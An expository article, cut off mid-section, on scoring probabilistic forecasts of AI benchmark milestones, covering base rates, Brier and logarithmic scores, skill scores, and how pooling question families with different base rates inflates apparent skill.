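# Base rates and skill scores for pooled yes/no forecasts of AI capability milestones

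## Milestone questions, base rates and skill scores

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often answer yes/no questions, such as whether any AI system will reach a stated score on a named benchmark by a stated date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage of them that a system gets right. Forecasters answer with a probability. After the date has passed, evaluators compare the probabilities with the outcomes and usually combine the results for many questions into a skill score, which measures how much better the forecasts were than a simple rule, such as always stating how often questions of that kind come out yes. Most of the methods come from meteorology, where forecasters have long had to show that their probabilities of rain or storms improve on local averages.

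### Milestone questions and their base rates

A milestone question resolves yes or no depending on whether an AI system reaches a stated result, usually a benchmark score, by a stated date. A typical example from Metaculus is *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. 293 forecasters answered the question, which resolved no.

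A milestone question has to specify the source of the score and when it will be checked, as well as the score and the date. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. It resolves using the scores that the Center for AI Safety reports at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on that day. It asks for a score, but adding a threshold would make it a milestone question. Such details can change the answer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review of a survey of 421 forecasters, the year-end result on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, was first given as 66.3%. A later correction raised it to 72.6%, which would have changed the answer to a question with a 70% threshold from no to yes.

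The base rate of a kind of question is the fraction of those questions that resolve yes. A family is a group of milestone questions expected to have roughly the same base rate, such as questions about one type of benchmark at one time horizon.

Questions about different thresholds on the same benchmark generally have different base rates, even when they share a deadline. Any system that scores 90% has also passed 50%, so a 90% question can't resolve yes more often than a 50% question, and in practice it does so much less often. Among the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review, for example, the best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), 82% on Cybench (cybersecurity exercises), 72.6% on OSWorld and 40.7% on FrontierMath. A 50% question would have resolved yes on three of the four, and a 90% question on none. However, the best SWE-Bench Verified score was already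 55% when the survey opened, so a 50% question about it would have been settled before anyone answered. Without that benchmark, a 50% question would have resolved yes on two of three, and a 90% question still on none.

Forecasters' probabilities usually show the same gap. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a market on the best score at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath's hardest tier. In May 2026, traders' prices for bands of scores added up to an 88% chance of a score of at least 50% and a 4% chance of a score of at least 90%. A base rate has to come from outcomes, so these forecasts can't be used as one.

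A forecaster can also neglect the threshold. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), researchers raised the threshold to 90% in a question about scores reached by June 2025 on Aider polyglot, a code-editing benchmark. The language model GPT-5.4 answered yes based on the general pace of improvement, although the best scores it cited were about 85%.

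### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. With N questions, forecasts pᵢ, and outcomes yᵢ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no,

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For example, Khoja put an 85% chance in *AI and Its Consequences* on a frontier system exceeding 90% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2026. If one does, the forecast's Brier score is (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225, and if none does, it is 0.85² = 0.7225.

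The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

LS = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

Under the logarithmic score, the same 85% forecast scores 0.16 if the outcome is yes and 1.90 if it is no. Lower is again better, but some writers drop the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. The two scores differ most for confident mistakes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

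Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true belief and by no other statement. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, tell the history, Glenn Brier was in 1950 the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of yes is b but states q. The expected score is

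b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

The first term does not depend on q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = b. A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 50% adds 0.04 to the expected score. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives this squared gap as the reason the Brier score is strictly proper. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is b ln(b/q) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q = b.

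The percentage of correct calls lacks this property. It counts a forecast as a yes above 50% and a no below, so a forecaster who believes 60% gets the same score by stating 99%. In the terminology of *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), such a measure is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but other forecasts can tie with it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores can affect who comes first.

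### Why a raw score needs a reference

Let b now be the base rate of a family of questions, and suppose a forecaster knows b but nothing that would tell one question in the family from another. The forecaster's best strategy is to state b every time, and the formula for the expected Brier score then gives b(1 − b). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to compare two kinds of question. The expected score is 0.25 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.0475 at a base rate of 0.05. The second score looks more than five times better, even though the forecaster is equally ignorant about the individual questions in both cases. The expected logarithmic score also depends on the base rate. It is 0.69 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.05.

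This makes rules of thumb about good Brier scores hard to use. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduces the forecasting benchmark KalshiBench, gives 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Anyone who answers 5% to every question in a family of hard thresholds with a 5% base rate can expect to score far below that range without any insight into particular benchmarks.

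The questions' base rates also limit how much a good forecaster can improve the average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions at a base rate of 50% and 50 at a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but only states the base rate on the 50% questions, and averages about 0.125. Another only states the base rate on the 5% questions but cuts the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better (lower) average, even though the first made no errors on half of the questions.

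Meteorologists deal with this by measuring skill, which the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, in its guide to verification methods, treats as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference forecast is the simple forecast against which the comparison runs. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, writes the general skill score as

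(A_f − A_r) / (A_p − A_r),

where A_f is the forecaster's score, A_r the reference's score and A_p the score of a perfect forecast. It is the share of the distance from reference to perfection that the forecaster has covered. A perfect Brier score is zero, so the expression reduces to the Brier skill score:

BSS = 1 − BS / BS_ref.

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 equals the reference, and a negative value means that the forecaster did worse than the reference.

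What a skill score means depends largely on the reference forecast. In meteorology, climatology is a forecast that always gives the base rate. Mason, in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, describes climatological probabilities as a statement that each outcome is as likely as it was over the reference period. When that rate matches the sample's base rate b, climatology's Brier score is b(1 − b), and *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses this quantity to judge forecasts of whether a weather variable will pass a threshold. Meteorologists also use persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. For a milestone that no system has yet reached, persistence gives a probability of 0%. Over a family of such questions it scores b, which is worse than b(1 − b) unless no question resolves yes. Evaluators of AI forecasters also use a constant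 50% forecast, which, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, scores 0.25 whatever happens.

### A worked example

Consider one family of 100 milestone questions, of which 30 resolved yes. The base rate is 0.3. Climatology states 30% on every question and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster sorts the questions into a promising group and a doubtful one, states 70% for the first and 20% for the second, and gets these results:

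| Forecast | Outcome | Questions | Squared error each | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | yes | 16 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 70% | no | 8 | 0.49 | 3.92 |
| 20% | yes | 14 | 0.64 | 8.96 |
| 20% | no | 62 | 0.04 | 2.48 |
| All | | 100 | | 16.80 |

The Brier score is 16.80/100 = 0.168, and the Brier skill score is 1 − 0.168/0.21 = 0.20, so the forecaster's squared error is a fifth lower than climatology's. A base rate near 0.3 is not unusual for sets of forecasting questions. For example, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the generated questions resolved yes, so climatology's Brier score is about 0.207 for every model that answers them.

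The same forecaster would have a skill score of 1 − 0.168/0.25 = 0.33 against a constant forecast of 50%. But climatology would score 0.16 against the same reference, so about half of the forecaster's apparent skill would come from knowing that questions in this family usually resolve no.

A skill of 0.20 may also be closer to the attainable maximum than it looks. About 67% of the questions in the promising group and 18% of those in the doubtful group resolved yes. Forecasting exactly those frequencies would have lowered the Brier score only from 0.168 to 0.1675. Any substantial gain would require sorting the questions more finely, and some of the remaining uncertainty may have been impossible to remove with the information anyone had at the time. Wheatcroft objects to skill scores partly because they measure progress towards a perfect score that is often out of reach.

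Turning a proper score into a skill score can also weaken the incentive for honesty. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) notes that skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper. This is because a skill score divides by the reference's score, which also depends on the outcome. In the extreme case of a single question, suppose the forecaster believes the probability of yes is 30% and the reference forecast is also 30%. If the answer is no, the reference's squared error is only 0.09, so any error by the forecaster counts heavily in the ratio. If the answer is yes, the reference's squared error is 0.49, and the forecaster's error counts for less. The forecaster therefore maximises the expected skill score by stating about 7%. The incentive to misreport weakens when one ratio is computed over many questions, because the denominator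 then varies less.

### Why evaluators pool questions

Computing skill within one family, as in the example, requires many resolved questions in that family, and AI benchmarks rarely provide them. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed covered five benchmarks, each with one year-end result. An evaluator can ask about several thresholds on one benchmark, but a single score resolves all of those questions. For example, a score of 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified resolves the questions at 60%, 70% and 80% as yes and the one at 90% as no. These four outcomes provide much less information than outcomes from four separate benchmarks would.

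The same survey shows how a skill score can fail when there are very few questions. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, and the other three questions resolved yes. The median forecasts for those three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give a Brier score of 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 from a constant 50% forecast. The Brier skill score is undefined because the formula divides by the Brier score of climatology, which is zero when the sample base rate is 100%.

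Somewhat larger families can still be too small to give a reliable base rate. If a family's true base rate is 5%, a sample of 20 independent questions has a 36% chance of containing no yes at all. Small samples can also bias skill scores. Wheatcroft shows this with a simple case of point forecasts from two systems that are equally good by construction. The expected skill of one against the other should be zero, but with N forecasts it is 1 − N/(N − 2), or −0.25 when N is 10. Meteorologists have a similar shortage of data in seasonal forecasting. Mason notes that agencies rarely issue these forecasts more than once a month and that few records go back further than about two decades.

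Their usual remedy is to pool forecasts from many places and periods into one sample. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research recommends large samples for reliability but warns that pooling unlike cases can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Evaluators of AI forecasters also pool, but they do not all use the same reference. KalshiBench compares each model with one base rate for its whole set of prediction-market questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket and uses a separate base rate within each stratum.

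Anyone who pools milestone questions has to choose which base rate the reference forecast uses, and the choice matters even for the four percentage-scored benchmarks of 2025. Thresholds of 50% and 90% on each benchmark give eight questions, three of which resolve yes. If the reference uses one overall base rate, its forecast is 37.5% for all eight, and a forecaster can beat it just by knowing that 90% is harder to reach than 50%. If it uses a separate base rate for each threshold, its forecast is 75% for the 50% threshold and 0% for the 90% threshold, and a forecaster gets no credit for that knowledge.

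## How pooling different base rates creates apparent skill

On the eight questions about the 2025 benchmarks, forecasting the separate base rate for each of the two thresholds gives a Brier score of 0.094, while forecasting the overall base rate gives 0.234. A forecaster who used only the separate base rates would therefore have a Brier skill score of 0.60, without any view on which of the four benchmarks would progress faster.

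A pooled skill score compares every forecast with one overall base rate. Whenever the question families in the pool have different base rates, a forecaster who predicts only each family's base rate will therefore appear to have skill. The amount of apparent skill depends only on those base rates and the number of questions in each family, so an evaluator can calculate it before looking at any forecasts.

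### The variance identity

Suppose family k has base rate pₖ and makes up a share wₖ of the questions. The overall base rate is then p = Σ wₖpₖ. The pooled reference states p on every question, and its Brier score is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the outcomes. That variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σ wₖ (pₖ − p)².

The first sum is the average variance within families, and the second is the variance of the family base rates around the overall rate. The identity holds because the first sum equals p − Σ wₖpₖ², since Σ wₖpₖ = p, and the second expands to Σ wₖpₖ² − p². Together they equal p − p², which is p(1 − p).

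Now take a forecaster who knows the base rate of each family and nothing else. Stating pₖ throughout family k gives a Brier score of pₖ(1 − pₖ) there, so the forecaster's score over the whole pool is the first sum. The pooled skill score is 1 minus the first sum divided by p(1 − p), which leaves

V = Σ wₖ (pₖ − p)² / [p(1 − p)].

V is the between-family share, the fraction of the overall outcome variance that comes from differences between family base rates. It is 0 when all families have the same base rate, and 1 when every family resolves entirely yes or entirely no and the pool contains both kinds.

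With two families of equal size and base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the overall rate is 0.5 and the pooled reference has a Brier score of 0.25. The average within-family variance is 0.09 and the variance of the base rates is 0.16, so V = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. A forecaster can get most of this apparent skill without knowing the base rates exactly. Stating 80% and 20% instead of 90% and 10% adds only 0.01 to the Brier score and still gives a pooled skill score of 0.60.

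Small differences in base rates create much less apparent skill, because V grows with the square of the gap. For two families of equal size whose base rates average 0.5, rates of 0.6 and 0.4 give V = 0.04, and rates of 0.7 and 0.3 give V = 0.16. The same gap produces a larger V when both rates are low, as they tend to be for hard thresholds. Base rates of 0.21 and 0.01 are 20 percentage points apart, like 0.6 and 0.4, but they give V = 0.10.

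### A running example

The following data are invented. An evaluator has 200 resolved milestone questions in three families. Most questions in family A resolved yes, family B was evenly split, and family C covers hard thresholds that systems rarely reached. The last column gives the Brier scores of one forecaster who answered all 200.

| Family | Questions | Resolved yes | Base rate | Brier score of the family base rate | Forecaster's Brier score |
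|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.10 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.20 |
| C | 120 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| All | 200 | 62 | 0.31 | 0.0965 | 0.09 |

The overall base rate is 62/200 = 0.31, so the pooled reference has a Brier score of 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.2139. The within-family average is 0.0965. The difference, 0.1174, is the variance of the family base rates, and V = 0.1174/0.2139 = 0.549.

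The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.09, which gives a pooled skill score of 1 − 0.09/0.2139 = 0.58. Stating the base rates of the three families (90%, 50% and 5%) would have given a skill score of 0.55. The forecaster improved on the family base rate only in B, and did slightly worse than it in A and C. The family base rates alone would have provided about 95% of the forecaster's total improvement of 0.1239 on the pooled reference.

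Pooling also compresses the scale. In this example, a forecaster who knows only the family base rates scores 0.55, which leaves 0.45 to separate that forecaster from a perfect one. Halving the error that the family base rates leave would raise the pooled score only from 0.55 to 0.77. Forecasters who answered the same 200 questions keep the same order, because their scores share a denominator, but they look more skilled and closer together than they are.

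### Two islands with no forecasting skill

Thomas Hamill, a meteorologist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, published a comparison in which wind-speed forecasts five days ahead appeared highly skilful, which did not match his experience of forecasts at that range. In *Measuring forecast skill* (2006), Hamill and Juras traced such results to pooling and demonstrated the effect with simulated weather.

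Hamill and Juras imagined a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands, where forecasters know each island's climate but can't predict the weather any better than that. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +α on island 1 and −α on island 2. The event to forecast is a maximum temperature above zero. For each day, they drew an ensemble of 100 simulated temperatures from the island's own distribution, independently of the actual temperature, and used the fraction above zero as the forecast probability. They generated 40,000 days per island for each value of α.

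A forecast of this kind contains no information about any particular day, so its skill should be zero. When α is zero, the two islands have the same climate and the pooled Brier skill score is about zero. As α increases, island 1 is above zero more often and island 2 less often, and the forecast probabilities change to match, but the pooled base rate stays at 50%. The reported skill therefore rises with α, and for very large α the forecasts appear nearly perfect.

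The variance identity gives the size of the effect. The skill score should be about 0.15 at α = 0.5, 0.47 at α = 1 and 0.91 at α = 2. At α = 1.28 the two base rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected score is the 0.64 calculated above. (Random variation in a 100-member ensemble lowers these values by at most 0.01.)

Hamill and Juras tested the Brier skill score and two other measures, and pooling raised all three in the same way. One of the other two was based on the area under the relative operating characteristic curve, known in machine learning as AUROC, so switching to a measure of ranking does not avoid the problem. They add that if the forecasts had been informative, pooling would still have made them appear more skillful than they were.

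Changing the event can remove the effect. If the question on each island is whether the temperature will exceed that island's own median, both base rates are 50% and V is zero. Some weather forecasters already do this. *QuantWeather* (2026), for example, divides rainfall into categories at quantiles of past observations, so that each category has roughly the same climatological probability. An evaluator of AI forecasts could similarly try to choose thresholds that seem about equally likely to be reached on each benchmark. But Hamill and Juras warn that a reformulated event may no longer answer the researcher's question. Someone who wants to know whether a system will reach 90% on a benchmark learns little from a forecast of whether it will reach 60%.

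Pooled references remain in use. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning system for weather forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, computes its Brier skill score against a single probability for all locations, estimated from the evaluation data. One of its example events is a location being close to a cyclone. Cyclones are far more common in some regions than in others, so part of any skill measured this way comes from knowing where they usually occur.

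### Families with uncertain outcomes dominate the score

The second experiment by Hamill and Juras isolates a different problem, which is how much each group counts. The event is now a temperature above 2, and both islands have a mean of zero. Forecasts for island 1 are again unrelated to the weather, but forecasts for island 2 have a correlation of 0.9 with it. Hamill and Juras then raised β, the standard deviation of temperature on island 2, from 1 to 3 and kept everything else the same.

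The combined score rises even though the quality of the forecasts, as measured by that correlation, never changes. It rises because temperatures above 2 become common on island 2, going from about 3% of days when β is 1 to 26% when β is 3. On island 1, they occur on 2.3% of days for every value of β.

The paper's detailed figures are for the equitable threat score, a measure for yes/no forecasts on which 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect. With β at 1, island 1 scored −0.002 and island 2 scored 0.42. The combined score was 0.19, close to the midpoint. With β at 3, island 2 scored 0.53 and the combined score was 0.50, even though half the days came from island 1, where the forecasts had no skill. More than 98% of the correct yes forecasts in the combined data came from island 2.

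The Brier skill score behaves similarly. With β at 3, the islands' different base rates alone would produce a V of only about 0.12, so most of the distortion has another cause. A skill score divides one total error by another, and a group with an uncertain outcome contributes more to the reference's total. Island 2 contributes about 89% of the error of a reference that uses both base rates, so giving each island its own base rate doesn't solve this second problem. Hamill and Juras point out that the only solution is to calculate skill on each island and then average the results.

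Hamill and Juras's slides for *Measuring forecast skill* include a smaller example. Two locations each have a 5% forecast of rain, and both stay dry. At the first, rain normally has a 5% chance, so the forecast equals climatology and has zero skill. At the second, the normal chance is 25%, and the skill is 1 − 0.05²/0.25² = 0.96. The two skills average 0.48, but adding the errors across locations before dividing gives 1 − 0.005/0.065 = 0.92, because nearly all of the reference's error comes from the second location.

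In the running example, family B corresponds to island 2. It has a fifth of the questions but accounts for 52% of the error from forecasting each family's base rate, while family C has three-fifths of the questions and accounts for 30%. A forecaster who is good at questions that could go either way will therefore do better on a single ratio than one who is equally good, relative to the base rate, at spotting the rare successes among hard thresholds.

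### Rainfall forecasts in the United States

Simulated islands can be made arbitrarily different, so Hamill and Juras also examined forecasts of real rainfall. These covered the contiguous United States one to two days ahead, on a grid with points about 32 km apart, for every January and February from 1979 to 2003. The same model and method produced them all. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours, and the measure was again the equitable threat score.

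This score starts with the hits, which are the yes forecasts that proved correct. It subtracts the number of hits expected by chance and divides by the number of cases in which the event was forecast or happened, after the same subtraction:

ETS = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits).

The expected number of chance hits is the number of yes forecasts times the number of yes outcomes, divided by the total number of cases. An invented year of rain forecasts from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research has 82 hits, 38 false alarms and 23 misses in 365 days. Chance would produce 120 × 105/365, or about 34, hits, and correcting for these chance hits gives a score of 0.44. The Working Group says that this correction allows fairer comparisons between climates, which is reasonable when each climate is scored separately. If an evaluator pools the climates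 first, the correction uses the overall frequency of rain and underestimates how many hits chance would produce.

The two equal families with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1 show how large the error can be. Suppose someone makes yes calls at random on 90% of the questions in the first family and 10% of those in the second. Hits then occur on 41% of all questions, but the formula's chance rate is only 25%. The equitable threat score is 0.47, even though the calls contain no information about individual questions. The 16-percentage-point difference is the same between-family variance, 0.16, that inflated the Brier skill score.

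For the US rainfall forecasts, putting all grid points into one table gave a score of about 0.415. When Hamill and Juras sorted the points into six categories by how often it rained more than 5 mm, scored each category separately and averaged the scores, weighted by number of points, the result was about 0.28. Using more than six categories made little further difference. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) uses the term "Simpson's bias" for this kind of gap between a metric's average over groups and its value on all the data at once.

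Credit for knowing local climates explains only part of the 0.135 gap. The forecasts scored much better in the south-east and along the west coast, where heavy rain is common in winter, than in the north-western Great Plains, where it is rare. Hamill and Juras attribute the high pooled score mainly to the extra weight that wetter areas receive, as in their second experiment, but they do not estimate how much each mechanism contributes. The pooled score gives wetter areas this weight without anyone having decided that it should, although someone who cares mostly about rainy places might want them to count for more.

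Other rainfall records show a similar connection between scores and local climate. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes Robert Winkler's analysis of US National Weather Service forecasts for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. The cities' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average frequency of rain. The correlation was still 0.76 for skill scores, but fell to 0.44 for a score Winkler designed to adjust for climatology. Some of the remaining correlation may exist because rain is easier to forecast in wet places.

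### Simpson's paradox and Cochran's warning

Hamill and Juras called this problem an example of Simpson's paradox in a January 2006 conference presentation, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) gives an artificial medical example. Among males, 57% of untreated and 62% of treated patients survive. Among females, the figures are 40% and 44%. The treatment seems to help both sexes, but in the combined data exactly half of the patients survive with or without it. This is because females, who survive less often, make up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated patients.

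Combining groups hides an association in the medical example but creates one in the island example, where forecasts and outcomes are unrelated on each island but strongly related in the pool. Statisticians knew about the second effect much earlier. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook Udny Yule first published in 1911, gives an example about inheritance. Half of the males and a tenth of the females have some attribute, which parents do not pass on to their children. Mixing father-son records with mother-daughter records nevertheless makes the attribute look hereditary, because 43% of the children of parents with the attribute have it, compared with 24% of the other children.

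Simpson repeats a general rule from the statistician Maurice Kendall that covers both the islands and the inheritance example. If two attributes are independent within each of two classes, they will not be independent in the combined population unless the class is unrelated to at least one of them. For milestone questions, the two attributes are a yes forecast and a yes outcome, and the class is the family. When base rates differ between families, family is by definition related to outcome. If a forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the easier family, family is related to the forecasts too, and the pooled forecasts appear skillful.

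Pooling can mislead even when a forecaster is equally good in every family, as Simpson's paper shows. In his medical example, the treatment has the same effect on the odds of survival in both sexes, yet combining the data gives a misleading answer. When the association is equally strong in every family, the pooled data will show that same strength only under an additional condition, such as the family having no relation to the outcome among questions that received the same forecast. Milestone families with very different base rates will seldom meet this condition.

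Cochran (1954), in *Some Methods for Strengthening the Common χ² Tests*, addressed the common practice of adding together several two-by-two tables, for instance from different hospitals, before testing for an association. As Hamill and Juras quote him, he accepted this only if the probability of the event, assuming no association, could be taken as equal in all the tables. If it varied, or the researcher merely suspected that it did, "this procedure should not be used." There is good reason to suspect that it varies across milestone questions with different thresholds.

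Cochran also proposed a statistical test of whether tables can be combined, and Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a related one in 1959. Hamill and Juras consider these tests hard to apply to weather forecasts because the tests assume independent cases, but neighbouring grid points tend to have similar errors. The same problem arises with AI milestones when several questions depend on one benchmark result.

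In their slides, Hamill and Juras consider the objection that a pooled skill score is correct relative to the overall base rate, which is simply a different reference. They accept that one can calculate scores this way but say that one shouldn't, because the varying base rate is a hidden variable that leads readers to false conclusions about skill.

Arithmetic alone can't decide who is right. Simpson showed this by reusing the numbers from his medical example for a pack of playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. The question is whether red cards are more likely than black ones to be plain rather than court cards. Red cards are more often plain among both the dirty cards and the clean ones. But the combined table, in which colour makes no difference, gives the sensible answer because dirt is irrelevant to the make-up of a pack. In the medical example, however, the patient's sex may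 well be relevant to the chance of survival.

Milestone families resemble the medical case because forecasters can see the benchmark, threshold and deadline before they answer, and so can their readers. A pooled skill score correctly measures the benefit of the forecasts to a reader who knew only that 31% of all the questions would resolve yes, but few readers are in that position.

### When pooling understates skill

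Pooling can also make a forecaster look worse. Hamill and Juras note that this would have happened in their second experiment if the good forecasts had been for island 1, where the event stayed rare, instead of island 2. In their experience, though, overestimates of skill are more common.

The two imaginary forecasters from Paleka and colleagues are an example. The first was perfect on the 5% questions but had a skill of 0 on the 50% questions, for an average of 0.5. The pooled reference scores 0.199 and this forecaster scores 0.125, so the pooled skill score is only 0.37. The second had a skill of 0.4 on the 50% questions and 0 on the 5% questions, for an average of 0.2, but has a pooled skill score of 0.50. Pooling understates the first forecaster's skill, more than doubles the second's and reverses their order.

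The first forecaster's pooled skill score of 0.37 is too low compared with the average of the family skill scores, because the forecaster's success is in the family with less uncertain outcomes. But it is higher than the 0.16 the forecaster would get from a score that keeps the single ratio and uses each family's own base rate as the reference. A pooled skill score can never be lower than that score, because the Brier score of the pooled reference exceeds that of the family base rates by the variance of the base rates, which can't be negative.

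## Grouping milestones and setting the reference base rate

In the running example, the questions were already sorted into three families, each large enough to give a usable base rate. With a real set of milestone questions, an evaluator has to form the families and estimate their base rates. Either choice can change the skill score even when the forecasts stay the same.

### Forming families in advance

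An evaluator can judge which questions are likely to share a base rate by using information available on the day the questions open, mainly the type of benchmark, the time horizon and the gap between the current best score and the threshold.

Time horizon has a large effect on the base rate even when nothing else differs. If AI systems have a 3% chance of reaching a milestone in any given month, the base rate is about 9% for a question with a three-month deadline and about 31% for one with a twelve-month deadline.

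Distance from the current best score to the threshold is a better guide for grouping milestones than the threshold itself. A threshold of 90% is remote when the best score is 40% and close when it is 88%. Percentage points are an imperfect measure of distance because the last few problems on a benchmark tend to be the hardest. The evaluator can instead divide the distance by the recent rate of improvement. If scores rise 4 points a month, a gap of 20 points is five months of progress. Comparing this estimate with the time left before the deadline combines distance and horizon in one number, so the evaluator needs fewer families.

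The evaluator should define the families before seeing any outcomes. In the running example, Family B had 20 yes and 20 no outcomes, and the forecaster's Brier score of 0.20 gave a skill of 0.20. Suppose someone who knows the outcomes tries different distance cut-offs until one splits the family into two halves, one with 15 yes outcomes and the other with 5. Using each half's own base rate lowers the reference's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1875, and the forecaster's skill drops to −0.07. A different search could just as easily have favoured the forecaster.

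Weather forecasters face the same temptation when they choose which regions and thresholds to evaluate. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, propose standards for forecasts sent to farmers. They place most trust in evaluations that fix the target beforehand, and they want results under both the old and new definitions if a threshold, region or lead time later changes. An evaluator who regroups milestone questions could likewise report results under both groupings.

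They also want a human to be able to certify that AI agents have not misused the test data. This matters to anyone who asks a language model to sort old milestone questions into families, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training.

### Why ever finer families fail

Broad families leave some of the inflation in skill scores. Suppose half the questions in family B had a true base rate of 80% and the other half 20%. A forecaster who knew only which half each question was in, and forecast that half's base rate, would have an apparent skill of 0.36 within the family. This is a reason to split the family, and the same reasoning seems to favour splitting repeatedly.

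If the families are too small, the reference starts to match the outcomes. If each family contains one question and the evaluator uses the observed frequency as the base rate, the reference is 100% for every question that resolved yes and 0% for every question that resolved no. Its Brier score is zero, so no forecaster can beat it, and the skill score is undefined.

The problem starts well before that point. When N questions with the same true base rate p are divided into K families, the expected Brier score of the observed family frequencies is

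p(1 − p)(1 − K/N).

Grouping milestones by three benchmark types, two horizons and three distances gives 18 families. With 200 questions, the expected reference score is 9% too low, and a forecaster who knows the true base rate appears to have a skill of about −0.10. If the same 200 questions are split into 40 families, the apparent skill is −0.25, and with 100 families of two questions each, it is −1.

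Small families also inflate the between-family share V. If an evaluator assigned questions to families at random, the expected V would be (K − 1)/(N − 1). For the three families in the running example, this is 0.01, far below the actual 0.549. For 40 families it would be 0.20, so an observed V of 0.25 would be weak evidence that the families really differed.

Hamill and Juras stopped at six rainfall categories because finer ones added little, although they had enough data for many more. A set of milestone questions usually runs out of data before finer groups stop being useful. It makes sense to start with a few families of questions and split one only if there was already a reason to expect different base rates and both parts are large enough to estimate them.

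### Estimating each base rate

The best source of a base rate is a long record of similar questions from outside the evaluation. Hamill and Juras recommend independent data. They accept the frequency in the evaluation sample for their long rainfall record but warn that it can be a poor estimate when the record is short.

When there is no independent record, the evaluator has to use the questions under evaluation. If s of a family's n questions resolved yes, the in-sample frequency is s/n. The leave-one-out frequency uses only the other n − 1 questions, so each question's own outcome does not affect its reference. Shrinkage moves the family's frequency towards the overall base rate, μ:

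(s + mμ)/(n + m).

The number m works like a count of imaginary extra questions that resolved yes at the overall rate.

Consider a family of five questions, one of which resolved yes. Suppose also that 3 of 20 similar questions in earlier years resolved yes, that μ is 0.31 as in the running example, and that m is 4. A forecaster states 20% on all five questions and has a Brier score of 0.16. The skill score depends heavily on the method:

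| Reference | Forecast for the yes question | Forecast for each no question | Reference's Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier questions | 15% | 15% | 0.163 | 0.02 |
| In-sample frequency | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out frequency | 0% | 25% | 0.250 | 0.36 |
| Shrinkage, all five questions | 25% | 25% | 0.162 | 0.01 |
| Shrinkage, leaving one out | 16% | 28% | 0.206 | 0.22 |

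The leave-one-out reference does badly because removing a question that resolved yes lowers the frequency of yes among the remaining questions, and removing one that resolved no raises it. Its forecast is therefore always lower for a yes question than for a no question in the same family. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual questions can beat it by giving every question the same sensible probability.

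### How large the small-sample biases are

If the n questions in a family are independent and have a true base rate p, a forecaster who states p for every question has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). A fair reference should therefore give this forecaster a skill score of zero.

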